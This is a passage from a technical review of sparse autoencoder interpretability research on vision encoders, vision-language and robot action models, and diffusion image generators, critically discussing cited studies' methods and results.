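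At layer 24, most features fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. One exception fired on seven bird species, about 12% of the bird classes in ImageNet. At layer 36, 90 features, less than 1% of the layer's total, fired on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. They included features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. The paper's discussion states that early layers align better with the hierarchy, which contradicts these results.

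In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed the class token with few active features, and linear classifiers trained on this token could not identify the images. As in CLIP, the class token contains little information from the patches at that point. Category information may therefore be missing only from the class token, since the patch vectors in the same layers could already hold some of it.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found that 479 of 491,520 SAE features across all 40 layers matched a WordNet category with a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the encoder's 61,440 original dimensions. The matches are therefore very unlikely to be chance, but they are rare. Because they are correlations, and members of a WordNet category often look alike, even a perfect match does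 not establish that DINOv2 represents the category itself. For example, a woodwind feature may respond to long tubes with keys.

### Classifying unfamiliar images

Olson and colleagues also tested whether SAE features help a classifier handle images unlike its training images. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either an encoder's original output or the SAE features computed from it. They then tested both on four other sets with ImageNet labels: new photographs (V2), pencil sketches, natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (A), and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons (R). The encoders were DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, an older convolutional network trained only on ImageNet. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

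| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE | ResNet | ResNet with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.23 | 83.84 | 79.67 | 81.85 | 80.14 | 78.28 |
| New photographs (V2) | 75.00 | 75.46 | 70.16 | 72.54 | 68.61 | 66.38 |
| Pencil sketches | 62.18 | 63.38 | 53.50 | 53.83 | 28.75 | 25.37 |
| Misleading photographs (A) | 58.19 | 61.83 | 42.07 | 39.56 | 5.00 | 2.61 |
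| Artistic renditions | 75.15 | 66.31 | 57.54 | 55.77 | 27.34 | 23.21 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation, but their figures are mixed. With DINOv2, the SAE raised accuracy on three of the four unfamiliar sets and lowered it by almost 9 points on the artistic one. With CLIP it raised accuracy on two and lowered it on two, and with ResNet it lowered accuracy on all four. Average accuracy across the four sets fell by 0.9 points for DINOv2, 0.4 for CLIP and 3.0 for ResNet. They also list four methods of fine-tuning a pretrained model, which score between 69.8% and 77.1% on the artistic set, all above DINOv2 with an SAE. On every other set, DINOv2 beats all four methods even without an SAE, so the SAE contributes little to its lead there.

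It is unclear why accuracy rose in some cases. Olson and colleagues suspect that training the SAE on ImageNet first makes the classifier easier to fit, and they note that more careful tuning might have raised the baseline scores. Sparsity may also contribute, since SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original vectors. But these results come from a weak penalty of 0.5, compared with 10 in the hierarchy study. With strict penalties, classifiers did better when they used the encoder's values before negative values were set to zero. Setting them to zero evidently discards information that helps with classification.

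This test measures how useful the features are to a new classifier, not what they do inside the model, because it did not involve editing the encoders. As in language models, SAE classifiers brought no consistent gain.

### Features shared between encoders

Comparing separate SAEs, as in the search for a Brazil feature, requires someone to match features by hand. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead trained one set of 6,144 features on three encoders together: DINOv2; SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text like CLIP; and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. Each encoder $i$ has its own SAE encoder and its own feature directions, but all three share the list of strengths $z$:

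$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(i)}(x^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(j)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(j)}\,z$$

At each training step, the program picks one encoder $i$ at random, computes $z$ from its patch vectors, and uses $z$ to reconstruct the vectors of all three encoders for the same images. The loss is the sum of the three reconstruction errors. A feature lowers this sum most if it helps reconstruct the vectors of every encoder, so training favours concepts that the encoders share.

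The joint SAE could partly reconstruct each encoder's activations from those of another, so the encoders do have structure in common. Shared features include the colours yellow and blue, curves, thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces, and animals with open mouths. To find out how widely each feature is shared, Thasarathan and colleagues calculated its firing entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i$$

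Here $p_i$ is the share of the feature's firings that come from encoder $i$. The score is 1 if the feature fires equally often for all three encoders, about 0.63 if it fires equally often for two and never for the third, and 0 if it fires for only one. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, with more than 1,000 features at the top of the range and few below 0.2.

A feature can fire equally often in all three encoders but on different patches, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often it fires in all three on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important features, this happened in 50% to 80% of firings. The averages were much lower, at 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ImageNet classifier and 27% for DINOv2.

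They also found that features which often fire in all three encoders at once contribute more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.89 among those that do so most often. They infer that the most important concepts are the most universal. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, though, because a feature that fires often has more chances to fire in all three and also has a higher average strength, which determines its importance score.

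An SAE trained jointly on three image encoders learned mostly different features from SAEs trained on each encoder alone. Only 38% of its features for the ImageNet classifier, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP had a close match in the corresponding single-encoder SAE. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training uncovers concepts that separate training misses. However, their baseline was a set of random vectors, not a second SAE trained on the same encoder, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation between training runs.

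### Depth and perspective

The features that fired only for SigLIP linked pictures with writing. One fired on both star shapes and the word "star", and another on musical instruments and written notes. The features that fired only for DINOv2 were geometric. They fired on lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, groups of objects at different depths, ground sloping uphill, and the corners and top faces of boxes.

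Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2's training explains the difference. The model learns to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image and to predict the content of hidden patches, and both tasks may reward attention to geometry. Their evidence is correlational because they looked at when the features fire, but did not suppress the perspective features to see whether DINOv2 became worse at a task that needs them.

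Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found similar features in SigLIP. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the middle layer of the SigLIP encoder inside Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model. To describe a feature, they added it to the encoder's activations for a blank image and asked Gemma what it saw. A search of the descriptions found one feature for a "long, receding perspective created by converging lines" and another for blurred backgrounds that create a sense of depth. These descriptions are evidence that adding the features changes what Gemma reports seeing, not just that the features fire on certain images.

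Ferrando and colleagues call the finding anecdotal, and the two studies differ in several ways. Thasarathan and colleagues used the final layer of SigLIP, while Ferrando and colleagues used a middle layer, so SigLIP might represent perspective in the middle layer but not in the final one. The match is also closer for perspective than for depth. A blurred background is a sign of depth in photographs, but it is not the same as objects placed at different distances.

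The SAE itself may account for the rest. Even if a feature in the joint dictionary fires only for DINOv2, SigLIP may still encode perspective in a different direction. The joint SAE could easily miss that direction, because it has only 6,144 features for three encoders and its loss favors shared features. The SigLIP result therefore undermines the claim that these concepts are unique to DINOv2, though DINOv2 may still represent them more strongly or keep them until its final layer. Training a separate SAE on SigLIP's final layer and searching it for the same features would help settle this.

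## What features have been found in models that join images with text or robot actions?

CLIP and similar models place pictures and captions in one space, but most of their features fire mainly for pictures or mainly for text, rather than for both a photograph of a surfboard and the word "surfboard", for example. Some pairs of features do seem to link pictures with text. Researchers have also edited features in these models and in robot controllers built on them. Some edits change the output as expected, but many features have little effect or an unclear one.

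### Two regions in one space

CLIP's contrastive training only requires a picture's vector to be more similar to its own caption's vector than to other captions' vectors, so picture and caption vectors can stay in separate regions of the space. This separation is called the modality gap.

Suppose CLIP represented each picture or caption as a vector of three numbers: the first separates pictures from text, the second stands for surfboards and the third for dogs. A surfboard photograph is (0.6, 0.8, 0), its caption is (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and a dog caption is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with its own caption and −0.36 with the dog caption, so CLIP matches it correctly. But its similarity to a dog photograph at (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.36, which is higher than its similarity to its own caption.

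In LLaVA, a vision-language model, an image encoder such as CLIP's computes a vector for each image patch, and a small adapter network converts these into the kind of vector that a language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors along with the user's prompt and generates a text answer. Olson and colleagues ran exploratory SAE experiments on LLaVA to study how it aligns images with language.

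### Features for pictures and features for text

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on the output vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and gave each feature a modality score:

$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

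The score compares a feature's average strength on pictures with its average strength on captions. A feature that fires only for pictures scores 1, one that fires only for text scores 0, and one that fires equally for both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group near 0.5. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted features by their average strength, almost all of the weight fell on single-modality features.

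Sparsity may encourage this result. In the example above, an SAE with a shared surfboard feature needs two features to reconstruct the photograph, the surfboard feature and a "picture" feature. A single feature pointing at (0.6, 0.8, 0) could reconstruct it alone, but that feature responds mainly to photographs.

Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction as a classifier to separate pictures from text. The most heavily used features often did this perfectly, but many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than chance. These weaker features still fire mostly for one modality, even though their directions hold almost no information about modality. The researchers attribute this to the SAE's cut-off. If a feature needs a score of 0.5 to fire, and surfboard photographs score 0.55 while their captions score 0.45, it fires only for the photographs.

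In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, some features respond to a concept in both text and images. One possible reason is that Claude processes both in the same layers, whereas CLIP uses separate encoders. But the Claude SAEs were trained only on text, so they had no image activations from which to learn separate image features. A fair comparison would require training SAEs for both models on the same mixture of text and images.

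### How separate features can link a picture to its caption

To find features that work together across modalities, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for each pair of features:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The average is over matching pictures and captions, and $d_i \cdot d_j$ is the cosine similarity between the two feature directions. Two features score highly if they both fire strongly on matching inputs and point in similar directions. In the example, the features pointing at the surfboard photograph and at its caption have a similarity of 0.28. If both fire with strength 1 on every matching picture and caption, their bridge score is also 0.28.

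The entries of the bridge score matrix sum to the average dot product between the reconstructed vectors of a picture and its caption, so the scores divide up the similarity that CLIP uses for matching. One SAE feature for surfboards in pictures had strong bridges to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

However, a high score does not prove that a pair of features helps CLIP choose the right caption. Two very common features may also fire together on mismatched pictures and captions, and the score does not account for this. Ablating the features and measuring how often CLIP still finds the right caption would be a more direct test.

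The common features were also much more reproducible than the rare ones. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 vectors, changing only the random starting point. After they paired the most similar directions, the average similarity between dictionaries was 0.16. But 512 features carried about 99% of the total strength, and the similarity for these was 0.92. Common features included "red" and "two women", while rare ones included yaks and Valentine's Day hearts.

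Changing the training mixture from five pictures per caption to five captions per picture changed how many features each modality received, but the strongest features stayed much the same. These features seem to depend little on the random start or the mixture. All the inputs came from COCO, so the features may still depend on the kind of photograph.

### How many CLIP features can be steered?

Joseph and colleagues measured how sharply each feature can change CLIP's output. They had CLIP classify images using 5,000 words in place of the ImageNet classes, which gave a probability for each word. They then set one feature to a high strength throughout the image and calculated

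$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$ before and after the edit. If no word had much probability to begin with, moving all of it to one word gives a score near 1. Spreading it evenly over five words gives about $5 \times (1/5)^2 = 0.2$.

Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10, and found that 10% to 15% of features in CLIP's deeper layers were steerable. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features sampled (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these were "perfectly" steerable, such as a dragon feature that pushed nearly all the probability onto the word "dragon".

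The score measures how concentrated a feature's effect is, not whether the words it promotes are related, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass, while one that spreads probability over more than ten related words would fail. One feature promoted "sand", "desert" and "beach" without favoring any one of them, perhaps because the vocabulary lacked the right word. Some features may also work only in combination with others, or the extreme strength may push the activation far outside its normal range.

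A similar share of CLIP's own neurons can be steered, but each layer has only 768 neurons, compared with 49,152 SAE features. In the last layer, a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50 of the 5,000 words, and a quarter of the features gave access to about 550. The SAE reached 11 times as many words because it has 64 times as many units, not because each feature is easier to steer.

### Suppressing misleading cues

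Joseph and colleagues compared ablating SAE features for hair colour and bird backgrounds with two controls. Ablating these features in the best ReLU SAE raised accuracy on the worst-classified group of faces from 77.8% to 86.7%, and on the corresponding group of birds from 22.4% to 36.6%. Ablating CLIP's own neurons raised accuracy on the faces to at most 80.6% and did not improve it on the birds. Ablating random SAE features left accuracy on both groups almost unchanged, so the gains depended on choosing the right features.

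The rule for those results allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%. Under a stricter rule that also protected overall accuracy, the best results were 81.1% and 24.6%. The face accuracies change in steps of 1/180, which suggests that the group has only 180 images. If so, the gain under the stricter rule would be six images, in the best of 12 layers and several SAEs.

Joseph and colleagues also tested typographic attacks, in which a word written on a picture misleads CLIP, so that an object with "tiger" written across it may be classified as a tiger. They found SAE features that fired more strongly after they added text to ImageNet pictures, included other features with similar directions, and suppressed all 495 in the last layer. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures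 fell by 0.7 points. An existing defence, which trains an extra token to place before the class name, scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same sets, so the SAE method alone did better only on the second. Using both gave 73%, 67% and 88%.

### Amplifying every active feature

Suppression requires someone to know which cue is misleading. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested an automatic edit called visual sparse steering, which amplifies all the features that are active for an image. A TopK SAE encodes CLIP's class token, the method multiplies the active strengths by $\gamma$, and it adds the resulting change to the original vector with a weight $\lambda$. Finally, it restores the vector's original length. Before that last step, the new vector is

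$$x' = x + \alpha(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + \alpha(\hat{x} - x), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$$

Here $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is close to the average vector of the training images. The second term moves the image's vector away from that average, and the third adds the SAE's reconstruction error. With $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 2$, $\alpha$ is 1, so the second term doubles the vector's distance from the average.

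The method improved CLIP's accuracy on all nine datasets tested when the SAE was trained on unlabelled images from the same dataset. The largest gain was 4.12 points, on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs. Replacing the final class token with its SAE reconstruction usually lowered accuracy.

A single SAE trained on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together was less reliable. The table shows the percentage of images that the smaller of two CLIP models classified correctly. For the "error limit" column, Chatzoudis and colleagues steered an image only if the shared SAE reconstructed it well enough.

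| Dataset | CLIP | Steered, own SAE | Steered, shared SAE | Shared SAE with error limit | Images steered under limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.52 | 64.63 | 64.63 | 100% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.76 | 52.69 | 48.81 | 51.79 | 0.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.64 | 58.14 | 59.73 | 58.65 | 98.63% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 27.69 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.09% |
| Food | 80.72 | 81.20 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.89% |
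| Flowers | 63.70 | 64.81 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.72% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53 | 80.95 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.82% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 54.80 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 6.97% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 31.61 | 34.65 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.52% |

The shared SAE lowered accuracy on birds, aircraft, scenes and satellite images. On the birds, its reconstruction was worse than using the average vector for every image, even though its training data included bird images. The error limit prevented most of the accuracy loss, mainly by leaving images unsteered, which also removed most of the gain on Caltech101. Even with a stricter limit, 54% of the satellite images were steered and accuracy fell to 30.39%. The Tiny-ImageNet figures are inconsistent. A looser limit left out only 0.66% of images, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than with no limit, a larger change than so few images could cause.

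The formula makes it hard to attribute the gains to the features. If the SAE reconstructed perfectly, the last term would be zero, and subtracting the average vector would produce the same edit without an SAE. The main comparison does not include that subtraction as a baseline.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried amplifying only features relevant to the task. They found 50 similar training images for each test image, then strengthened the features that were more active in neighbours from the likely class than in the other neighbours. When they used the neighbours' true labels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 63.96% to 85.40% for the larger CLIP model. They conclude that SAEs contain useful features that are hard to select, because a feature can matter for reconstruction without mattering for classification. But most of the gain comes from the labelled neighbours, since the same procedure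 on CLIP's original vectors reached 84.12% on CIFAR-100 and beat the SAE version on Tiny-ImageNet by 84.07% to 81.55%.

### Interpretable features that do not steer

A feature with a clear meaning might be expected to steer well. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on 65,536 features from a late layer of the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA. They scored every feature in two ways:

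- **Interpretability.** An automatic tool, CLIP-Dissect, records how strongly the feature fires on each of a set of images. It compares this pattern with CLIP's similarity between the same images and each word or phrase in a list of 1,197. The best match becomes the feature's label, and the closeness of the match is its score.
- **Steerability.** The researchers give LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to a high value at every position, and ask for one word describing the picture. The score is the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's word and the feature's label. This follows the steering set-up of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*.

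They then divided the features at the average of each score.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

About 81% of features were below average on interpretability, steerability or both. Because these scores are judged against the average, this percentage is little help in judging how good the features are in absolute terms. The relation between the two scores is more informative. Overall, 38.7% of features were above average on interpretability and 43.9% on steerability. If the scores were unrelated, 17.0% of features would be above average on both, and the actual figure was only slightly higher, at about 19%. A version of LLaVA with DINOv2 as its encoder gave a similar result, with 19.8% above average on both.

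The label affects both measures. A feature for something missing from the list gets a poor label, so LLaVA's answer may not match it even if the steering worked. Coverage also depends on the list. The SAE had features labelled with 96.3% of the list's 1,197 entries, but with only 55.3% to 72.8% of the concepts in two larger lists related to ImageNet, and 28.0% of 20,000 common English words. The low figure for common words is unsurprising, since many of them have no obvious visual meaning. The gaps in the ImageNet lists are more notable because the SAE was trained on ImageNet.

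Kulkarni and colleagues responded by deleting the lowest-scoring features, keeping about 30,000, and adding units trained to represent specific missing concepts. Average interpretability for LLaVA rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and steerability on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. Deletion explains nearly all of the improvement, since the retained features alone averaged 0.238 and 0.252. The new units were more interpretable (0.323) but less steerable (0.219). Their main benefit is letting users choose which concepts to include.

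### General and memorised features in robot models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It usually combines a pretrained vision-language model with a part that generates actions, and developers fine-tune it on recorded demonstrations. Some VLAs succeed over 90% of the time on LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, but fail almost completely when researchers systematically change the scene. This suggests they memorise movements instead of learning general skills.

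Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, looked for signs of memorisation inside two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They measured when each feature fired during the demonstrations, working by time step rather than by token because each time step spans many image and text tokens. They described each feature with four measures: the share of episodes in which it fires, how many separate times it switches on per episode, how long it stays on, and its average peak strength.

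For example, a grasping feature might fire in 60 of 100 episodes, switching on twice per episode for 10 of the 200 steps each time. Its coverage is 0.6, its onset count is 2 and its relative run length is 10/200 = 0.05. This feature looks more general than one that fires in a single episode, once, for 150 steps, which has a coverage of 0.01, an onset count of 1 and a relative run length of 0.75 and looks memorised. Swann and colleagues labelled a random sample of features by hand, then trained a classifier on the four measures to sort the rest.

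| Model and demonstrations | Active features | General features | Share general |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

These counts from Swann and colleagues combine four layers of π0.5's vision-language part and five layers of OpenVLA. The general features include several for grasping, which fire across different scenes, tasks and types of grasp. Memorised features fire on very similar scenes. Swann and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on small datasets increases memorisation, while diverse data, or methods that protect the vision-language part during fine-tuning, produce more general features.

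The high share of memorised features may overstate what the robot model has memorised. The classifier has only two categories, so a feature for a rare object could count as memorised because the object appears in few episodes. The SAE may also memorise episodes itself. It has only 40 tasks to learn from, so it can reduce its error by devoting features to particular episodes, whether or not the robot model represents those episodes distinctly. Analysing both versions of π0.5 on the same demonstrations would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the data used to train and score the SAE.

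Steering gives more direct evidence for the general features. When Swann and colleagues added a single feature's direction to the model's activations on LIBERO, the robot's behaviour changed. Adding general features produced behaviour that matched their apparent meaning across tasks and scenes. These directions can therefore control the robot's movement, although this does not show that its normal behaviour depends on them.

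Such tests are demanding, as *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out, because the model outputs movements instead of readable text, so researchers must run the robot to see what an edit does. That study links features to key moments in the robot arm's motion. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reuses the four measures to compare features across different types of robot model. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang combined SAEs with other methods in over 25,000 robot runs on three models, and found that vision dominates when these models combine their inputs. A feature that seems to stand for grasping may therefore respond largely to what a grasp looks like on camera.

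## What features have been found in image generators?

Image generators contain features for objects, materials, colours and artistic styles, and editing these features often changes the picture as expected. Causal tests are easier in generators than in encoders because researchers can edit a feature and look at the resulting image. The main difficulty is that a diffusion model runs the same network many times to make one image, so the effect of an edit depends on which runs researchers apply it to.

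### The denoising loop

Developers train a diffusion model by mixing images with random noise and having a network predict the noise. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, write the mixture as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the image, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets the balance at step $t$. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.81, the mixture is 0.9 times the image plus 0.44 times the noise, and the image is easy to see. When it is 0.01, the mixture is 0.1 times the image plus 0.99 times the noise, and the image is almost invisible. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it and repeats, often for 20 to 50 steps. Many models do this in the compressed space of a VAE, which turns the final code into pixels.

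Early in this process, the network's input is almost pure noise, and the prompt is the main guide to what the picture should contain. In the last steps, the input is a nearly finished picture that needs only small corrections. The activations therefore change during the process, even at a position that ends up as part of the same apple.

Older generators use a U-Net, which shrinks the image grid in stages, processes it at a bottleneck and enlarges it again. Some of its blocks contain transformer layers that combine information from different positions and from the words of the prompt. A diffusion transformer instead divides the compressed image into patches and processes them like a vision transformer.

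### A division of labour in SDXL Turbo

Researchers can avoid the problem of time by studying a model that needs only one step. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a version of the U-Net model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that can make an image in one to four steps. They used each block's update (its output minus its input) to isolate what that block contributes. Of the 11 blocks that take in the prompt, they chose the four with the largest effect on the image.

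Surkov and colleagues ran the model for one step on 1.5 million captions. Each block has a 16 × 16 grid of positions, so this gave 384 million vectors per block. The best SAEs used TopK and had 5,120 features, with 160 active at each position. Explained variance was still rising as they increased the number of active features.

The researchers studied each feature by examining images on which it fires strongly and by turning it on in chosen regions while the model generated new images. A block on the shrinking path appeared to affect the overall composition, one early on the enlarging path to add details, and the next one to set colour, texture and style. The bottleneck block was harder to interpret, and editing it had less effect. Users of the model already knew about the composition and style blocks, so the SAEs' main contribution is to break each block's work into individual features.

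### Moving features from one image to another

Surkov and colleagues also built RIEBench, a benchmark that tests whether features can carry a visual property from one image to another. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny". The model generates both images from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks the animal in each. The researchers rank the features in the marked areas by

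$$\gamma_i = \frac{s_i^{\text{source}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{source}}} - \frac{s_i^{\text{target}}}{\sum_j s_j^{\text{target}}}$$

where $s_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ inside the marked area. They then generate the target image again, adding features typical of the source and subtracting features typical of the target. A good edit brings the image closer to the source prompt, as measured by CLIP, while changing the rest of the picture little. They measured the change with LPIPS, a learned score of how different two images look.

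The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit, such as changing an object, a pose or a background. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples of each kind and kept only those where the generated images and the marked areas were correct, which left 296. The results therefore apply to cases where the model followed both prompts.

They compared SAE features with neurons and with a simple form of activation steering, which transfers the whole difference between the two sets of activations. For the same amount of change to the image, SAE features came closer to the source prompt in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting objects, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture. The steering baseline was also highly effective. As the SAE method transfers more features at normal strength, its edit approaches the baseline's, apart from the SAE's reconstruction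 error. The advantage of SAE features is that researchers can transfer only part of the difference.

The benchmark partly supported the division of labour. For edits to colour, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from the style block. For the other edits, most came from the detail block. The composition block supplied few, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because painting with its features had strong effects. The benchmark's design may explain this, since two images made from the same noise and almost the same prompt often have similar layouts, leaving the composition block little difference to transfer. The counts also reflect how strongly features fire, so they do not measure each block's effect on the image.

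### From one step to many

The SAEs trained on SDXL Turbo's single step also worked in its four-step mode and in the original SDXL, which takes many more steps. They still explained much of the variance, and their features could still steer the image. Surkov and colleagues also found that the active features change little from one step to the next, but small changes could add up over many steps. If the feature strengths at neighbouring steps had a cosine similarity of 0.95, those at the first and sixth steps could have nothing in common.

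Steering SDXL required one adjustment. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

Suppose that adding a feature to either run shifts its prediction by $\delta$, and that $w$ is 7.5. Adding the feature to both runs shifts the result by only $\delta$, because the difference between the two predictions stays the same. Adding it to the prompt run alone shifts the result by $7.5\delta$, and also subtracting it from the empty run increases the shift to $14\delta$. Surkov and colleagues used this last method after finding that adding a feature to both runs weakened its effect.

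They also steered Flux-schnell, a diffusion transformer, after training a new SAE on one of its layers. The method therefore worked on a different architecture, but the SDXL Turbo dictionary itself transferred only to a closely related model.

### When composition and style become fixed

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied a full 50-step process in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They collected activations from three U-Net blocks at the start, middle and end of the process, and trained a separate SAE for each block at each time.

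To label the features, the researchers ran object detection and segmentation on finished images and recorded which objects overlapped with the areas where each feature had fired. They could then use the features active at an early step to predict where each object would appear. For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", they predicted the rough position of the men, dirt and trees using features from the first step, even though the model's own prediction at that step shows no recognisable content when turned into an image.

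The paper's sampling method normally adds no new noise during generation, so the prompt and the starting noise together determine the final image. Information about the layout must therefore be present from the start. The SAEs add evidence that the network has already converted this information into features that match objects.

Tinaz and colleagues then edited the features. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they strengthened the apple features in one quarter of the image and suppressed them elsewhere, which moved the apples into that quarter. To change the style, they added a style feature at every position. The outcome depended on the time of the edit:

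- **Early steps.** Editing features can control the composition.
- **Middle steps.** The composition no longer changes, but the style does.
- **Final steps.** Only small details of texture change.

These results fit the denoising process, since the final steps start from a nearly finished picture and have little noise left to remove. The boundaries between the stages are approximate because the study covers only three points in the process. The edit for composition is also stronger than ablation because, as Tinaz and colleagues define it, it subtracts the apple direction everywhere outside the chosen quarter, even where the apple features were inactive.

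Surkov and colleagues point out that SDXL Turbo, like Stable Diffusion, sets composition before colour and texture. Stable Diffusion does this over its denoising steps, but SDXL Turbo is a one-step model, so the order appears across the blocks of the network.

### An SAE that knows the step

If researchers train a separate SAE for each denoising step, each dictionary has its own features, so they cannot follow one feature through the whole process without matching features between dictionaries. A single SAE for all steps avoids this matching, but the scale and average of its inputs change as the noise decreases.

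TIDE, the method of Huang and colleagues, corrects for this change inside the SAE. It adjusts each activation $x$ with a scale and a shift that depend on the step:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}) + \text{shift}$$

The starting values come from the part of the generator that makes a similar adjustment in its own layers. Huang and colleagues tested the method on PixArt, a diffusion transformer, and averaged the results over all 28 of its layers.

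| SAE | Patches used per image | Error on new images | Cosine similarity on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| TIDE | All | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| Ordinary | 1 in 16 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 1 in 16 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

TIDE reduced the error by 17% to 19% and trained faster. But using fewer patches per image improved the cosine similarity more than TIDE did, probably because neighbouring patches are so alike. The reconstructions are also less impressive if the stated sparsity of 5% means that 5% of features are active. The dictionary is 16 times as wide as the activation, so the SAE would be using 0.8 active features for every dimension it reconstructs.

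Huang and colleagues report features at three levels: the class of an object, its parts and other meaningful regions, and 3D structure. They also used the features to edit images and transfer styles.

### Features that record when something changed

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, took a different approach. Their SAE, called ReSAE, encodes the whole history of one image position at once. If it simply joined the activations from all the steps, most features would describe content that carries over from one step to the next. ReSAE therefore fits a linear prediction of each activation from the one before it and keeps only what the prediction misses:

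$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose a necklace appears at the fourth of six sampled steps and then stays. We can write its presence as (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). If we predict that each value repeats the previous one, the residuals are (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A single feature can mark when the necklace appeared, and carrying its value forward recovers the original sequence.

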